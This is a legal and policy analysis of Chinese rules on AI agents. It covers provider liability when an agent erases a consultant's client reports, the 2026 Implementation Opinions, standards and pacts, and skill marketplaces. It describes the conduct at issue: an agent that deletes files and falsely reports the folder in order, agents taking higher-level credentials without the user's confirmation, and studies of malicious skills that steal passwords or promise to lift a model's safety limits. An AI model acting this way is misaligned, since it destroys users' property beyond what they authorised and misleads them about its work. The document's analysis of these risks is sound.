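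Article 7, the provision on generative AI services, was shaped by an analogy with online infringement. If a model generates content that damages someone's reputation or privacy, the provider becomes liable if it fails to act promptly after the injured person notifies it. The notice must contain preliminary evidence and the person's real identity. Sun points out that the notice no longer needs a web address, because the content comes from a model and not a web page, and that the remedy is now to stop generating the content and block the prompts that produce it. This adaptation is sensible for a chatbot that keeps repeating a slander, but it doesn't help a person whose agent has deleted a folder once, because the deletion is complete before anyone could send a notice.

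### Decided cases

The courts' decisions so far concern output. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about applying to a university and got wrong information about one of the university's campuses. When the user objected, the chatbot insisted it was right, promised 100,000 yuan if it proved wrong, and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan. The court dismissed the claim, in December 2025 according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) and in January 2026 according to Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG. Neither side appealed.

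The court made two findings that bear on agents. First, an AI system has no legal personality and cannot declare an intention, either for itself or as its provider's agent or messenger, so the promise did not bind the company. Second, the court applied a fault standard to the company. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), it considered whether the company strictly reviewed illegal content, gave explicit disclaimers about the tool's limits, and took practical measures to improve accuracy. CTILS notes that the company had used technical measures common in the industry to improve accuracy.

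Providers don't always win. People's Court Daily mentions a case in which a court held a provider liable after its AI invented a criminal offence. In November 2025, however, the Jinshan district court in Shanghai held the user liable for infringing output in a copyright case and cleared the platform, which had a complaints mechanism and copyright clauses in its user agreement (Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026*, 2026). Some litigation has involved agents themselves, but it was about competition. The Hangzhou Intermediate Court heard a case on "AI agent traffic hijacking" in the spring of 2026, according to the May 2026 issue of the law firm 植德's *人工智能月刊*.

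The finding on promises doesn't release users from orders their own agents place. In Hangzhou the question was whether the company had spoken through its chatbot. A user who sends an agent shopping has chosen to act through it, and under Article 48 of the E-Commerce Law, a contract made through an automated system binds the party using the system. The seller of the hundred boxes can therefore normally hold the user to the purchase. The user can return many online purchases within seven days without giving a reason, or ask a court to cancel the contract for serious mistake. But perishable goods are excluded from the seven-day rule, and a cancelled hotel booking may still cost money. To recover any remaining loss, the user would have to claim against the agent's provider, in much the same way as for lost files.

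### An agent that erases client reports

Suppose a self-employed consultant subscribes to a platform's agent, which runs on servers the platform rents from a separate cloud company. The consultant installs a free skill for sorting files, gives the agent access to a work folder and asks it to tidy up. The agent misclassifies thirty client reports as old drafts, deletes them and sends a message that the folder is in order. The consultant has no backup, and rewriting the reports costs 40,000 yuan.

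Article 186 of the Civil Code lets the consultant sue the provider either for breach of contract or in tort. A contract claim looks easier because Article 577 generally requires no proof of fault, but the consultant would have difficulty showing what the provider promised. The user agreement probably offers access to software, warns that AI makes mistakes and advises users to keep copies.

Such clauses are not always effective. A company that supplies standard terms must draw attention to those that limit its liability, and a court can strike out terms that limit it unreasonably. Article 506 voids any clause that excludes liability for property loss caused deliberately or by gross negligence. The consultant would have a fair argument for gross negligence if the provider had received a hundred complaints about erased folders and changed nothing, but one unexpected failure would hardly support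 it. Even a successful claim covers only losses that the provider could have foreseen when it made the contract, though lost work documents should qualify if the agent was sold for office tasks.

In tort the consultant has to prove fault, and the Hangzhou test has to be adapted to an agent's actions. Reviewing illegal content is irrelevant here. A disclaimer still matters, but it has to warn that the agent may delete files, not just that its answers may be inaccurate. The equivalent of measures to improve accuracy would be asking before deletion, moving files to a recycle bin first, and keeping a log. Because the court compared the company with its industry, a provider whose competitors all ask before deleting would have trouble justifying an agent that does not. No Chinese court is known to have applied the test this way yet. It is also doubtful whether files count as property for a tort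 claim, because Article 127 of the Civil Code leaves the protection of data to other laws.

The liability rule may depend on how the agent is sold. If the agent is built into a phone, as Xiaomi's miclaw is, the consultant could argue that the phone is a defective product, which would make the maker liable without fault. Sun's factors for judging a defect include the system's ability to learn by itself and how much control the user has. Sun treats generative AI differently because it mainly outputs information, but that reason applies poorly to software that erases files. A court that follows the Hangzhou decision, however, would probably treat a subscription to a desktop or hosted agent as a service and require fault.

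The cloud company that hosts the agent did not choose the deletion and has no contract with the consultant. It would be liable only for its own failings, such as losing backups it had promised to keep. A user who rents the server directly and sets up OpenClaw with the host's template does have a contract with the host, and could argue that the template gave the agent too much access by default. When the platform owns the cloud, as in case A, the provider and the host are the same defendant.

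The consultant downloaded the skill for free and probably has no contract with its author, which leaves a claim in tort. If the skill told the agent to remove duplicates without checking with the user, the author was arguably careless. An author who planted the instruction deliberately is almost certainly liable and may face prosecution.

An honest author may invoke the Opinion's article on open-source software. According to the text quoted in *最高院出台新规* (You Yunting, 2026), courts may find a developer not liable for free, open-source code modules if the developer has publicly explained their functions and security risks. You Yunting, a lawyer, checked the licences of four well-known Chinese models (DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B) and found disclaimers but no description of risks, which may not be enough to qualify. The same would apply to a skill published under a standard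 licence with no warning that it deletes files.

It is doubtful that the exemption covers skills. It concerns modules needed for developing AI software, whereas a file-sorting skill is a finished add-on and may contain no code. The article is also in the Opinion's part on intellectual property disputes, and a dispute over erased reports is not one. Even so, the article directs courts to weigh licence terms, safety measures and disclosure, and a court reluctant to ruin a student financially over a free skill could borrow this reasoning. Fang Jianzhong (2026), in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, considers the exemption's boundaries too vague to apply easily.

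A court can reduce compensation when the claimant contributed to the loss, and defendants could argue that the consultant did so by giving an agent the right to delete the only copies of paid work. If several defendants acted separately, Article 1172 of the Civil Code divides liability by each one's responsibility, or equally if the shares can't be determined. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), the law professor Shen Weixing explains that the Opinion applies this rule to accidents in cars with assisted driving. The consultant still owes the clients their reports and can't refuse to deliver them by blaming the software.

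The consultant has to show that the reports existed, that the agent erased them, that the loss comes to 40,000 yuan and, in tort, that the defendant was at fault. Showing that the agent erased the reports may be hardest, because the consultant sees an empty folder, which a syncing error or a mistaken click would also leave. The provider holds the record of what the model received and which command it returned, and the host may hold the server's log.

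The Opinion offers some help with this. Sun reports that courts may collect or preserve evidence that a party can't obtain, and may presume a claim to be true if the party controlling electronic data withholds it without good reason. Courts go further in copyright cases. Liu Yan (2026) reports in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* that once the claimant makes an initial showing, a developer that denies infringement must produce evidence about its training data and how the model works. A similar rule would suit agent cases, where the provider also controls the evidence. But if the provider never recorded the agent's steps, there is no log for a court to demand or for the provider to withhold.

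The burden of proving fault could shift if personal data is involved. Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law presumes that a handler of personal information is at fault when it infringes a person's rights in that information. In *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任*, Zhu Xiaofeng (2026) applies this presumption to AI-generated false personal information when the infringer is such a handler, and ordinary fault otherwise. If the erased reports described named individuals, those people might have an easier claim than the consultant, whose only loss is the work.

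The family in case C is worse off than the consultant. If OpenClaw erases photographs from the family's laptop, the family has no seller or host to sue. The model's provider returns a command as text, and the family's own installation carries it out. The family does have the log, if it knows where to look.

### General law or rules for agents?

Many Chinese lawyers think existing law can handle agents. Sun describes the court's approach as translation, in which judges adapt familiar tools, such as fault and notice, to new facts and leave disputed questions open until cases accumulate. The consultant's case supports this view up to a point. Contract law already covers disclaimers, courts can compare a provider's precautions with its competitors' under tort law, and the E-Commerce Law settled who is bound by automated orders years before AI agents were available. A fault standard also protects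 small developers, whom strict liability could drive out of the market. Shen adds that the rule doesn't dampen innovation, because providers without fault don't have to pay.

Others want more specific rules. Fang thinks the standard for judging fault is not workable enough and expects separate guidance for fields such as generative AI and self-driving. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), a commentary on the website of the Communist Party's theory journal, Zhong Yan calls for defined decision rights, limits on behaviour and a way to trace what an agent has done. The Implementation Opinions of May 2026 had already taken up limits on delegated decisions as policy. A statute may follow, since 植德's July 2026 issue reports that the planning commission called for faster work on an AI law.

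The case for relying on general law is stronger on who should pay than on prevention and proof. Few people will sue over a lost folder. Consumer law offers extra damages for fraud, but only three times the price of the service or 500 yuan, whichever is higher, which is small for a cheap subscription. It also covers only purchases for daily life, so a consultant who bought the agent for work may not qualify. Most failures will therefore never reach a judge who could set a standard for "fault", and the regulator can rely only on the content duties and a strained reading of Article 13.

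A few binding duties would fix most of this without a new liability regime. Examples include asking the user before an irreversible step, keeping deleted files for a time, and recording the agent's actions in a form the user can read. These duties would prevent many losses, give regulators something to inspect, and give courts a standard for judging fault. Fixed duties could become outdated quickly, and constant confirmations could make agents useless. Those are good reasons to limit the duties to deletions, payments and messages to other people, where mistakes are hardest to undo.

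## What did China's 2026 policy on agents add?

China's regulation of agents was still "nascent" in October 2025, according to DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025). The Implementation Opinions of 8 May 2026 then gave officials and companies a common definition of agents, a way of dividing decisions between user and agent, and a plan for two levels of supervision. Standards and industry pacts followed over the next six months. A seller of personal agents who ignores these documents commits no offence under them, but a court could use them as evidence of what a careful company would do.

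### Who decides, the user or the agent

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the planning commission and MIIT jointly issued the Opinions. In the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official calls them "a concrete measure" for carrying out the State Council's 2025 programme to spread AI through the economy. Much of the text is industrial policy. In the full translation by Geopolitechs, 19 of the 38 numbered points describe uses for agents, from diagnosing crop pests to organising court files, while ten deal with safety and governance.

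The Opinions define an agent only by its abilities, such as memory and autonomous decision-making. The definition therefore covers OpenClaw on a family laptop, a bank's risk-control system and a cleaning robot, whereas the 2023 generative AI measures cover only services offered to the public. This breadth does little harm for now, because being classed as an agent creates no duties. It would matter if a later rule used the same definition, since a chatbot with memory and a search tool might then count as an agent.

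Point 6 covers what an agent may do without asking the user, which the content rules don't address. It separates decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make by itself. Users keep the right to know about the agent's own decisions and to have the final say over them, and the agent may not go beyond what the user authorised.

The agencies did not assign any specific decisions to these classes. Point 6 calls for clear boundaries but does not define them or say who should. Geopolitechs lists the questions this leaves for product designers, such as whether an agent may place orders, make payments, delete files or email customers unprompted. A company whose agent deletes files without being asked can therefore still claim to follow point 6.

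The user's final say is the strongest part of the text, and it would restrict such a company if taken seriously. A user who learns of a deletion afterwards has no say unless the files can be restored, so the agent would have to ask first or keep a copy. The consultant who lost thirty client reports could argue this, but the provider would reply that asking the agent to tidy the folder and giving it access amounted to authorisation. A binding rule would have to settle whether users authorise each act or a whole type of act, which Point 6 leaves open.

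### The tier for consumer agents

Point 11 of the Opinions sorts agents by the setting in which people use them and by their possible impact. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the cyberspace authorities and the sector's regulators decide where companies may use agents, and apply measures such as filing, testing and product recall. In lower-risk fields, such as daily entertainment and office work, officials are to rely on companies' own compliance assessments, information reporting, platform governance and industry self-regulation.

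A personal agent that sorts mail and fills in spreadsheets belongs in the lower tier. So does the agent that erased the consultant's reports, because the tier depends on the field, so a large loss to one person doesn't change it.

Payments are harder to assign to a tier. Point 22 lists online shopping and bill payment among the consumer uses that the agencies want to encourage, but the central bank supervises payment as a financial service. Since the tier depends on the setting, one agent could be in the lower tier when it drafts a letter and in the upper tier when it transfers money or interprets a medical report. The Opinions contain no list of sensitive sectors that would settle such cases.

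The lower tier also gives no exemption from existing procedures. A policy opinion can't suspend a departmental rule, so a hosted agent offered to the public still needs filing or registration under the 2023 measures. Filing in the upper tier would presumably be an additional requirement and cover the particular use.

The tiers were still largely a plan in the autumn. The city of Beijing issued ten measures on agents in October, but it promised only to "explore" a tiered and classified system for supervising them, as 孙明源 reports in *十条举措让智能体更“能干”* (2026).

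### Did the Opinions become binding on 15 July?

The Opinions contain no effective date and no penalty, whereas a departmental rule comes with an order that states when it takes effect. Commentaries that say the Opinions became enforceable on 15 July 2026 are mistaken. In the closing part, the three agencies undertake to coordinate their work, refine supporting policies and monitor progress. When reporters asked what would happen next, the CAC's official gave the same answer and mentioned no date. Xinhua's English announcement, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), calls them "guidelines" and gives no effective date either.

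Under point 11, the strictest part of the Opinions, authorities apply filing, testing and recall "in accordance with laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards". A regulator who wants to recall an agent would therefore still need the power to do so under another text.

The CAC and four other agencies issued the Anthropomorphic Measures, a departmental rule, on 10 April, and they took effect on 15 July. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, explains in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) that the final version covers only services offering "continuous emotional interaction" and expressly excludes productivity assistants.

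The two documents are easy to confuse because *zhinengti* can mean either a task agent or a user-made chat character. The *zhinengti* functions that Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen closed on 15 July were the chat characters. In *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (崔爽, 2026), the professor Sang Jitao says that task agents such as work assistants fall outside the new rules because they involve no continuous emotional interaction. A personal agent could still come under the Measures if its seller also made it act as a devoted friend.

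### Standards and pacts since May

| Document | Date in 2026 | Issuer | Whom it binds, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent interconnection standards | June | National standards authorities | Nobody, unless a contract or later rule refers to them |
| Pact on personal information | July | Internet Society of China | 31 first signatories, by their own promise |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September | TC260 | Nobody; it is guidance |
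| Wuzhen convention on agents | November | 20 organisations | The founders, by their own promise |
| Agent security standards | Planned | TC260 | Nobody yet; voluntary unless the state makes them mandatory |

The interconnection standards attracted the most attention abroad because of their identity codes, which distinguish one agent from another so that, for example, a shop's system can check which agent is placing an order. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that the state broadcaster described a unified identity framework for all AI agents. But no agent has to carry a code, because the seven documents are only "guiding technical documents", according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*. Such documents rank below even China's ordinary voluntary standards.

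The series covers the overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, and how agents describe themselves, find each other, interact and call tools. The China Electronics Standardization Institute led the drafting with more than 30 organisations, including Huawei and Tsinghua University, according to 马 in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*. That article counts eight documents instead of seven. MIIT's explanation, *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), describes the series as preparation for large numbers of agents working together across platforms.

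Consumers would benefit mainly in disputes with outsiders, for instance if a stranger's agent placed an order in their name. A code wouldn't help users find out why their own agent emptied a folder. The network also hardly exists yet. Ao Li, vice-president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, says in *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (崔爽, 2026) that connections between different companies' agents are still being technically validated.

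The July pact covers personal information. The Internet Society of China, which TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) calls the China Internet Association, published it, and the signatories include Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance's cloud company Volcengine. CAICT's chief engineer said signatories must control risks when they collect, store and process data, according to 凤凰网科技's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布* (2026). The Personal Information Protection Law already requires most of this, so a company that breaks the pact will often have broken the law too and can be penalised under it. In August the Payment and Clearing Association of China added a self-discipline pact on agent payments.

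The Wuzhen convention is broader. Its 20 founders include Tencent, Alibaba, Ant, Huawei, Xiaomi, Baidu and Douyin, and its eight measures range from trust systems to user rights. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) links it to the Opinions, which called for associations and large companies to write their own rules. The founders promise to assess risks in advance, monitor running agents and cut off abnormal ones, and to "strive" to ensure that models, plug-ins and skills come from reliable sources. They accept supervision by industry bodies and the public, but the public has no complaints procedure, and no penalty for a breach has been announced.

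TC260's work may have more influence in the long run, because officials use its texts as checklists. Its general guide to AI risks and countermeasures is the AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0 after versions in 2024 and 2025. The second version separated risks inherent in the technology, risks from its use, and wider risks derived from that use. The Opinions use similar terms in calling for "intrinsic" security and limits on "application-derived" risks. The framework therefore shapes how officials think about agents, though a company can't be fined for departing from it.

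TC260 also has a programme specifically for agents. Its 90-page report, which Concordia AI summarises, examines perception, planning, memory and action, and identifies 11 security threats with measures against each. It proposes eight new standards and prioritises six of them for the next one to two years. A basic security framework is first on the list, and others cover testing, connections between agents and classifying applications by security level. TC260's separate guide to deploying OpenClaw-type agents is also voluntary.

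The document closest to consumer products is a June guide from Xinhua's website, CAICT and other organisations. It grades assistant-type agents from L1 (basic protection) to L5 (resistance to persistent, advanced attacks). 曹素妨 and 向思敏 (2026), in *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布*, report that the guide requires a person to review high-risk operations and, in financial services, anything that moves money. Buyers could use the grades to compare products. But the guide also recommends an "authoritative" knowledge base for assistants, and Xinhua offers one, which weakens the case for treating the guide as a neutral standard.

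### The argument over soft rules

The strongest reason for soft rules is that the products change quickly. A rule written in March for programs that users install themselves would not have covered the move to agents inside chat apps by summer. TC260 can revise its framework every year, as it has done so far, while a law usually takes several years to pass.

The Anthropomorphic Measures also show that a vague binding rule can lead companies to close services. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, attributes the closure of the character functions mainly to compliance costs and uncertainty about risk. In *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”* (宋欣悦 and 温沐夏, 2026), Xue adds that nobody can say exactly how much interaction counts as emotional, so companies preferred to withdraw the service altogether. A binding version of point 6 that left "autonomous decisions" equally undefined could drive useful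 agents off the market.

Companies may also take precautions voluntarily. Zhu Dianjun, a Tencent vice-president, told 崔爽 that the company's approach to trustworthy AI involves automatically blocking high-risk operations, recording data access and tool calls, and making accidental losses recoverable. These are most of the safeguards that the consultant's agent lacked. But Zhu's description, which includes unified accounts and permissions, seems to fit corporate software better than an assistant in a chat app. A company can also drop a voluntary safeguard when it slows the product down.

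Courts can give soft rules legal effect. In 2014, the Supreme People's Court decided a competition dispute between Qihoo 360 and Tencent and accepted an earlier Internet Society of China convention as a reference for recognised business ethics. A judge could use the Wuzhen convention or the June guide in the same way to decide whether an agent's provider was at fault, since the Hangzhou Internet Court has already compared a chatbot company with its industry. The consultant could then argue that a provider that signed a promise to monitor its agents and cut off abnormal ones should have noticed the mass deletion.

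This remedy is still weak because the consultant would have to sue and prove everything else. Users are not parties to the pacts and can't enforce them directly unless a company repeats the promise in its user agreement or advertising. The credit evaluation scheme in point 14 of the Opinions covers companies that hide defects or advertise falsely, but joining is voluntary, and companies that do these things have the least reason to join. Pacts also don't cover anyone outside the large companies, including the student who uploads a skill and the foreign project behind OpenClaw.

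The conduct that point 6 is meant to prevent continues. On 6 November the China Industrial Internet Research Institute warned of agents that find and use higher-level credentials without the user's confirmation and leave no approval record. 人民网's *手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026) quotes the warning, which mentions deletion among the possible results. MIIT issued a notice the same day on devices with pre-installed agents. It is firmer because devices need the ministry's approval to connect to the telecom network. It also calls for better management of the channels through which users download agents.

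The argument from speed is convincing for identity codes and connections between agents, because engineers don't yet know which designs work. It is much less convincing for the basic protections. An agent should ask before permanently deleting a file whatever model or protocol it uses, and a rule requiring this written in May would still be sound in December.

### A general AI law

Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether protections of this kind need a general AI law. Concordia AI describes three expert drafts of such a law. Groups at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law each wrote a comprehensive draft of around 30 pages. On 9 April 2026, a group at Nanjing University led by Chen Kun published a 13-page "basic law" that leaves the detail to later regulations. Chen would add separate statutes on risk, promoting innovation and the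 state's own use of AI.

Two articles in state media that month opposed a unified law, one arguing that conditions were "not ripe" and the other that a systematic statute was "not advisable". Their main concern was that such a law would be too rigid for a technology that changes quickly. Xue describes the current approach as regulation in "slices", in which officials take one use of AI at a time and write requirements for its particular risks, as they did in the Anthropomorphic Measures.

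The Nanjing draft partly addresses the concern about rigidity, since ministries could revise the detailed rules without returning to the legislature. But users of agents would gain little until the ministries had written those rules. The draft's high-risk category covers activities that affect life, safety or major property, and systems whose automated decisions may cause systemic risk, so it would probably not include an agent that erases one person's mailbox.

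A statute could still do two things that soft rules and piecemeal regulation can't easily do. First, it could give separate duties to developers, providers, deployers and users, and rights to the people affected, as the Nanjing draft does. A harness developer or a cloud host would then have its own legal role, though lawmakers would have to make sure that a family running OpenClaw at home did not become a "deployer" with a company's obligations. Second, it could authorise much larger fines than ministries can set in their own rules.

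The government has not committed to a single comprehensive AI law. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan calls for faster work on AI legislation, according to *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, a policy briefing. The plan also calls for legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, which could be met by either a short basic law or more laws on specific topics.

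## Who answers for third-party skills and their marketplaces?

A person who writes a harmful skill answers for it under general civil and criminal law. A Chinese marketplace that distributes the skill probably also has the duties of an app store, but officials wrote the app store rules before skills existed. The rules fit skills that contain a program fairly well, but they fit most skills badly because most are only a page of written instructions.

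### Where Chinese users get skills

ClawHub, OpenClaw's own marketplace, held 2,857 skills in early February 2026 and 67,453 on 31 May. The May figure comes from *ClawHub Security Signals*, a study by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues at the OpenClaw Foundation and Nvidia. In February, publishing a skill required only a single text file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), and no marketplace tied skills to a verified identity.

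By May, ClawHub was reviewing skills automatically. One scanner searches a skill's text and code for dangerous patterns, and VirusTotal, a service that pools about seventy antivirus engines, checks the files for known malware. Nvidia's SkillSpector looks for instructions that give an agent more power than the skill's stated purpose needs. A language model then weighs the results, along with the skill's origin, and rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. Signing, which would let users check that a skill comes from its stated publisher, was still a proposal.

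In March Tencent Cloud opened SkillHub, a marketplace for Chinese users. Vonng's *Tencent Cloud 'Reduced' the Lobster King's Load by 180 GB*, a sarcastic post on a developer's blog, says Tencent copied more than 13,000 skills from ClawHub to its own servers and credited the source in a small note. ClawHub's open-source licence permits copying. But Caixin's *Tencent Denies Copying Claims by OpenClaw Creator* (2026) reports that Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, complained that Tencent had copied the skills without supporting the project and that automated requests had raised the server bill. Tencent replied that SkillHub was a localised mirror, which in its first week had served about 180 gigabytes to users while drawing only one from ClawHub, according to TechNode's *Tencent responds to OpenClaw SkillHub dispute* (2026). Within days Tencent became a sponsor of OpenClaw, according to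 Caixin's *Tencent Joins OpenClaw Sponsors After Data Scraping Spat With Founder* (2026). SkillHub has since opened SkillPay, a platform for paid skills, according to 证券时报's *腾讯SkillHub上线Agent付费技能商业化平台SkillPay*.

Other Chinese companies obtain skills differently. The social network Xiaohongshu lets its users upload them. Tencent gets the skills for Xiaowei from owners of WeChat mini-programs, so it already knows who writes them.

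Many foreign marketplaces are more like directories than stores. *Context Matters* (2026), which analysed 238,180 distinct skills, found that most of the files are on the code-hosting site GitHub and that marketplaces mainly help people find them. A listing can therefore outlast the file or lead to a different one. *Inside the Skill Market* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) checked 13,564 software-engineering skills from four marketplaces and found that 2,067 linked to repositories that no longer existed. *Context Matters* also demonstrates how an attacker could take over skills that two marketplaces list.

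### How many skills are malicious?

Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from under 0.2 percent to about 20 percent, because they cover different dates and use different tests. The best-known count is in *ClawHavoc* (2026), for which the security company Koi audited every skill on ClawHub. All but six of the malicious skills it found came from one campaign. A typical one looked ordinary but told the user to first install another program, which stole passwords and other data.

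*Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that Antiy, a Chinese security company, traced skills in the same campaign to twelve publisher accounts. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, cites an early estimate by Bitdefender, a competing security company. *SKILLLITE* (2026) summarises a larger academic study that counted a skill as malicious only if its behaviour confirmed that it was.

| Count | Skills examined | Test | Malicious |
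|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February 2026 | 2,857 | Audit of all of ClawHub | 341 (12%) |
| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 | Continued scanning of ClawHub | 824 (about 8%) |
| Antiy, 5 February, in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* | Not stated | Tracing skills to publisher accounts | At least 1,184 |
| Bitdefender, early February, in Unit 42 | Not stated | The company's own analysis | About 17% |
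| Academic study in *SKILLLITE* | 98,380 | Confirmed behaviour | 157 (0.2%) |
| Koc and colleagues, 31 May | 67,453 | ClawHub's automated rating | 206 (0.3%) |

The high figures date from a few weeks when a handful of accounts uploaded skills in bulk to a small marketplace. One account published 677 of the 1,184 skills Antiy counted. *SKILLLITE* reports that Cisco attributed over 800 skills to the campaign, roughly 20 percent of ClawHub, but Koi's totals for mid-February give only 8 percent. The low figures have weaknesses too, because a behavioural test misses skills that misbehave only under conditions the testers did not create, and the May figure is the marketplace's assessment of its own skills.

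Larger numbers usually include skills that are risky but not malicious. ClawHub rated 25,504 skills, or 38 percent, as suspicious in May, and *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) found that platform signals marked more than 30 percent of the skills it collected as suspicious or malicious. Koc and colleagues describe the suspicious rating as a reason to review a skill before trusting it. One skill with this rating, a television controller written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, had a description that didn't fully disclose how others could send it commands. Honest authors also make mistakes. *SkillProbe* (2026) cites an audit of 31,132 skills in which 26 percent had at least one vulnerability, and skills that included scripts were about twice as likely to have one.

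Even a small share of malicious skills can affect many people. In August 2026 Zenity Labs reported a family of malicious skills with 1.7 million downloads, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. Its makers cloned existing skills and added the harmful code later. The download figure probably overstates the number of victims, since the attackers in February's campaign inflated theirs to rank higher.

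Chinese authorities have responded with warnings. CNCERT warned of malicious plug-ins in March, and its later guidance addressed ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. The guidance did not address marketplaces separately. On 9 June CNCERT published a notice on harmful skills, along with its second list of them. It gave two examples, one that promised to remove a model's safety limits and one that used the user's computer to mine cryptocurrency. CNCERT asked operators to check where skills come from, and advised companies to keep a list of approved skills and individuals to use official channels. Using official channels offers limited protection, because February's malicious skills were on OpenClaw's official marketplace.

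### Is a skill an application?

Most Chinese duties on distributors apply to companies that distribute "applications", so a marketplace's position depends largely on whether a skill is one.

| Product | Runs in | Permissions | In the 2022 app provisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | The phone's operating system | Its own, which the user can grant or refuse | Yes |
| Mini-program | A host app such as WeChat | Those the host passes on | Yes |
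| Browser plug-in | The browser | Those it declares to the browser | Yes |
| Skill | An agent | Usually whatever the agent has | Not by name |

A skill most resembles a browser plug-in, since neither is useful alone and both change what a host program does. The main difference is that a browser makes a plug-in declare its permissions, whereas a typical agent follows a skill's instructions with its own authority. This makes skills more dangerous, and Unit 42 concludes that a malicious skill can act through accounts the agent is already logged into.

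Article 2 of the CAC's provisions on mobile apps, in force since August 2022, defines distribution as "publishing, downloading, dynamic loading" and similar services. Its open-ended list of examples includes app stores, mini-program platforms and browser plug-in platforms. In dynamic loading, a host program fetches a component when it needs it, which is a fair description of how an agent uses a skill.

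Article 26 defines a mobile app as "application software" that runs on a mobile smart device and provides information services to users, but Article 2 includes platforms that distribute browser plug-ins, most of which run on desktop computers. A marketplace would therefore have a weak argument that the rules exclude skills for an agent on a laptop or a rented server because those skills never run on a phone.

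A stronger objection is that a page of text isn't software. A skill needs only its main text file, and in May about 80 percent of ClawHub's skills had nothing else. Only 10 percent came with code files, so on a strict reading of "software", the app provisions would cover only those skills.

The strict reading has an odd result, though, because an agent will run a harmful command whether a skill holds it in a script or in its text. Cao, Lu and colleagues found commands written in the text of 79 percent of the software-engineering skills they examined. Koc and colleagues write more generally that an installed skill "becomes part of the agent's effective program".

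A regulator who adopted this view would need a limit, or every online tutorial containing a command would count as an application. One workable limit is whether the author has packaged the text for an agent. A skill has a name and description so that an agent can select and follow it without anyone reading it, whereas a person who reads a tutorial decides whether to type the command. No Chinese regulator is known to have taken a position on this, but the CAC's broad reading of the public-opinion test suggests that it would not exempt a marketplace on the argument that skills are not "software".

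Skill authors have good reason to fear the same reading. App providers have their own duties, and since 2023 MIIT has required companies and individuals to file their apps before distribution. Applying this to skills would require filing each of tens of thousands of short text files, many written by hobbyists. The sensible solution is to treat the marketplace as a distributor without treating every author as an app provider. The provisions don't draw that distinction, so the CAC would have to draw it in guidance or by not enforcing the rules against authors.

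### The rules on distributors, one by one

| Rule | What the distributor must do | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| App provisions (2022), Articles 17, 19 and 20 | File with the local cyberspace office, verify providers' identity, review listings and updates | None of its own |
| Deep synthesis rules (2023), Article 13 | Check that deep synthesis apps have their assessments and filings | None of its own |
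| Labelling measures (2025), Article 7 | Ask whether an app generates content and check its labelling materials | None of its own |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 50 | Remove malicious software it knows about, keep records, report | 10 million yuan |
| Network data regulations (2025), Article 40 | Set third parties' data duties and supervise them | 1 million yuan |
| Network data regulations (2025), Article 41 | Check apps for data security and stop distributing those that fail | 1 million yuan |

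The identity check would probably have done the most to hinder the February campaign. Article 19 of the app provisions requires distributors to verify the identity of anyone who applies for a listing, using a combination of details such as a phone number, an identity card number or a company registration number. An attacker can buy stolen identities, but twelve of them cost more than twelve week-old accounts, and each gives the police a lead.

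A mirror can't easily comply, because developers don't apply to have their skills copied. Those behind the 13,000 skills that Tencent reportedly copied had not applied to SkillHub, so Tencent had no chance to verify them. Calling SkillHub a mirror helped Tencent in its dispute with Steinberger but would not help it with the CAC. Tencent could ask the developers to register and drop the skills of those who don't reply, or accept that it is the provider of what it copied.

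Article 20 requires review of apps that apply "for listing or updating". Reviewing updates matters for skills because the makers of the family that Zenity Labs found added the harmful code after publication. A directory that only links to GitHub can't meet this duty, because the author can change the file there without the directory knowing. For the listing review, the article mentions unlawful names, icons and descriptions, false identities and illegal lines of business. A skill that steals passwords could easily pass such a check. The article mentions data security risks only in the duty to manage apps already on offer.

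The deep synthesis and labelling rules apply only if the product generates content. Article 7 of the labelling measures requires a distributor to ask providers "whether they provide AI generation and synthesis services". The question would come up often in China, because *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* found that Chinese-language skills on ClawHub are concentrated in uses such as making media, producing social media posts and financial services, whereas English ones are more technical. The answer depends on whose model generates the content. If a skill sends the user's request to the author's own video generator, the author provides a generation service, and the marketplace should ask for the filing and the labelling materials. If the skill only tells the user's agent how to write a better video prompt, the model's provider already has those duties.

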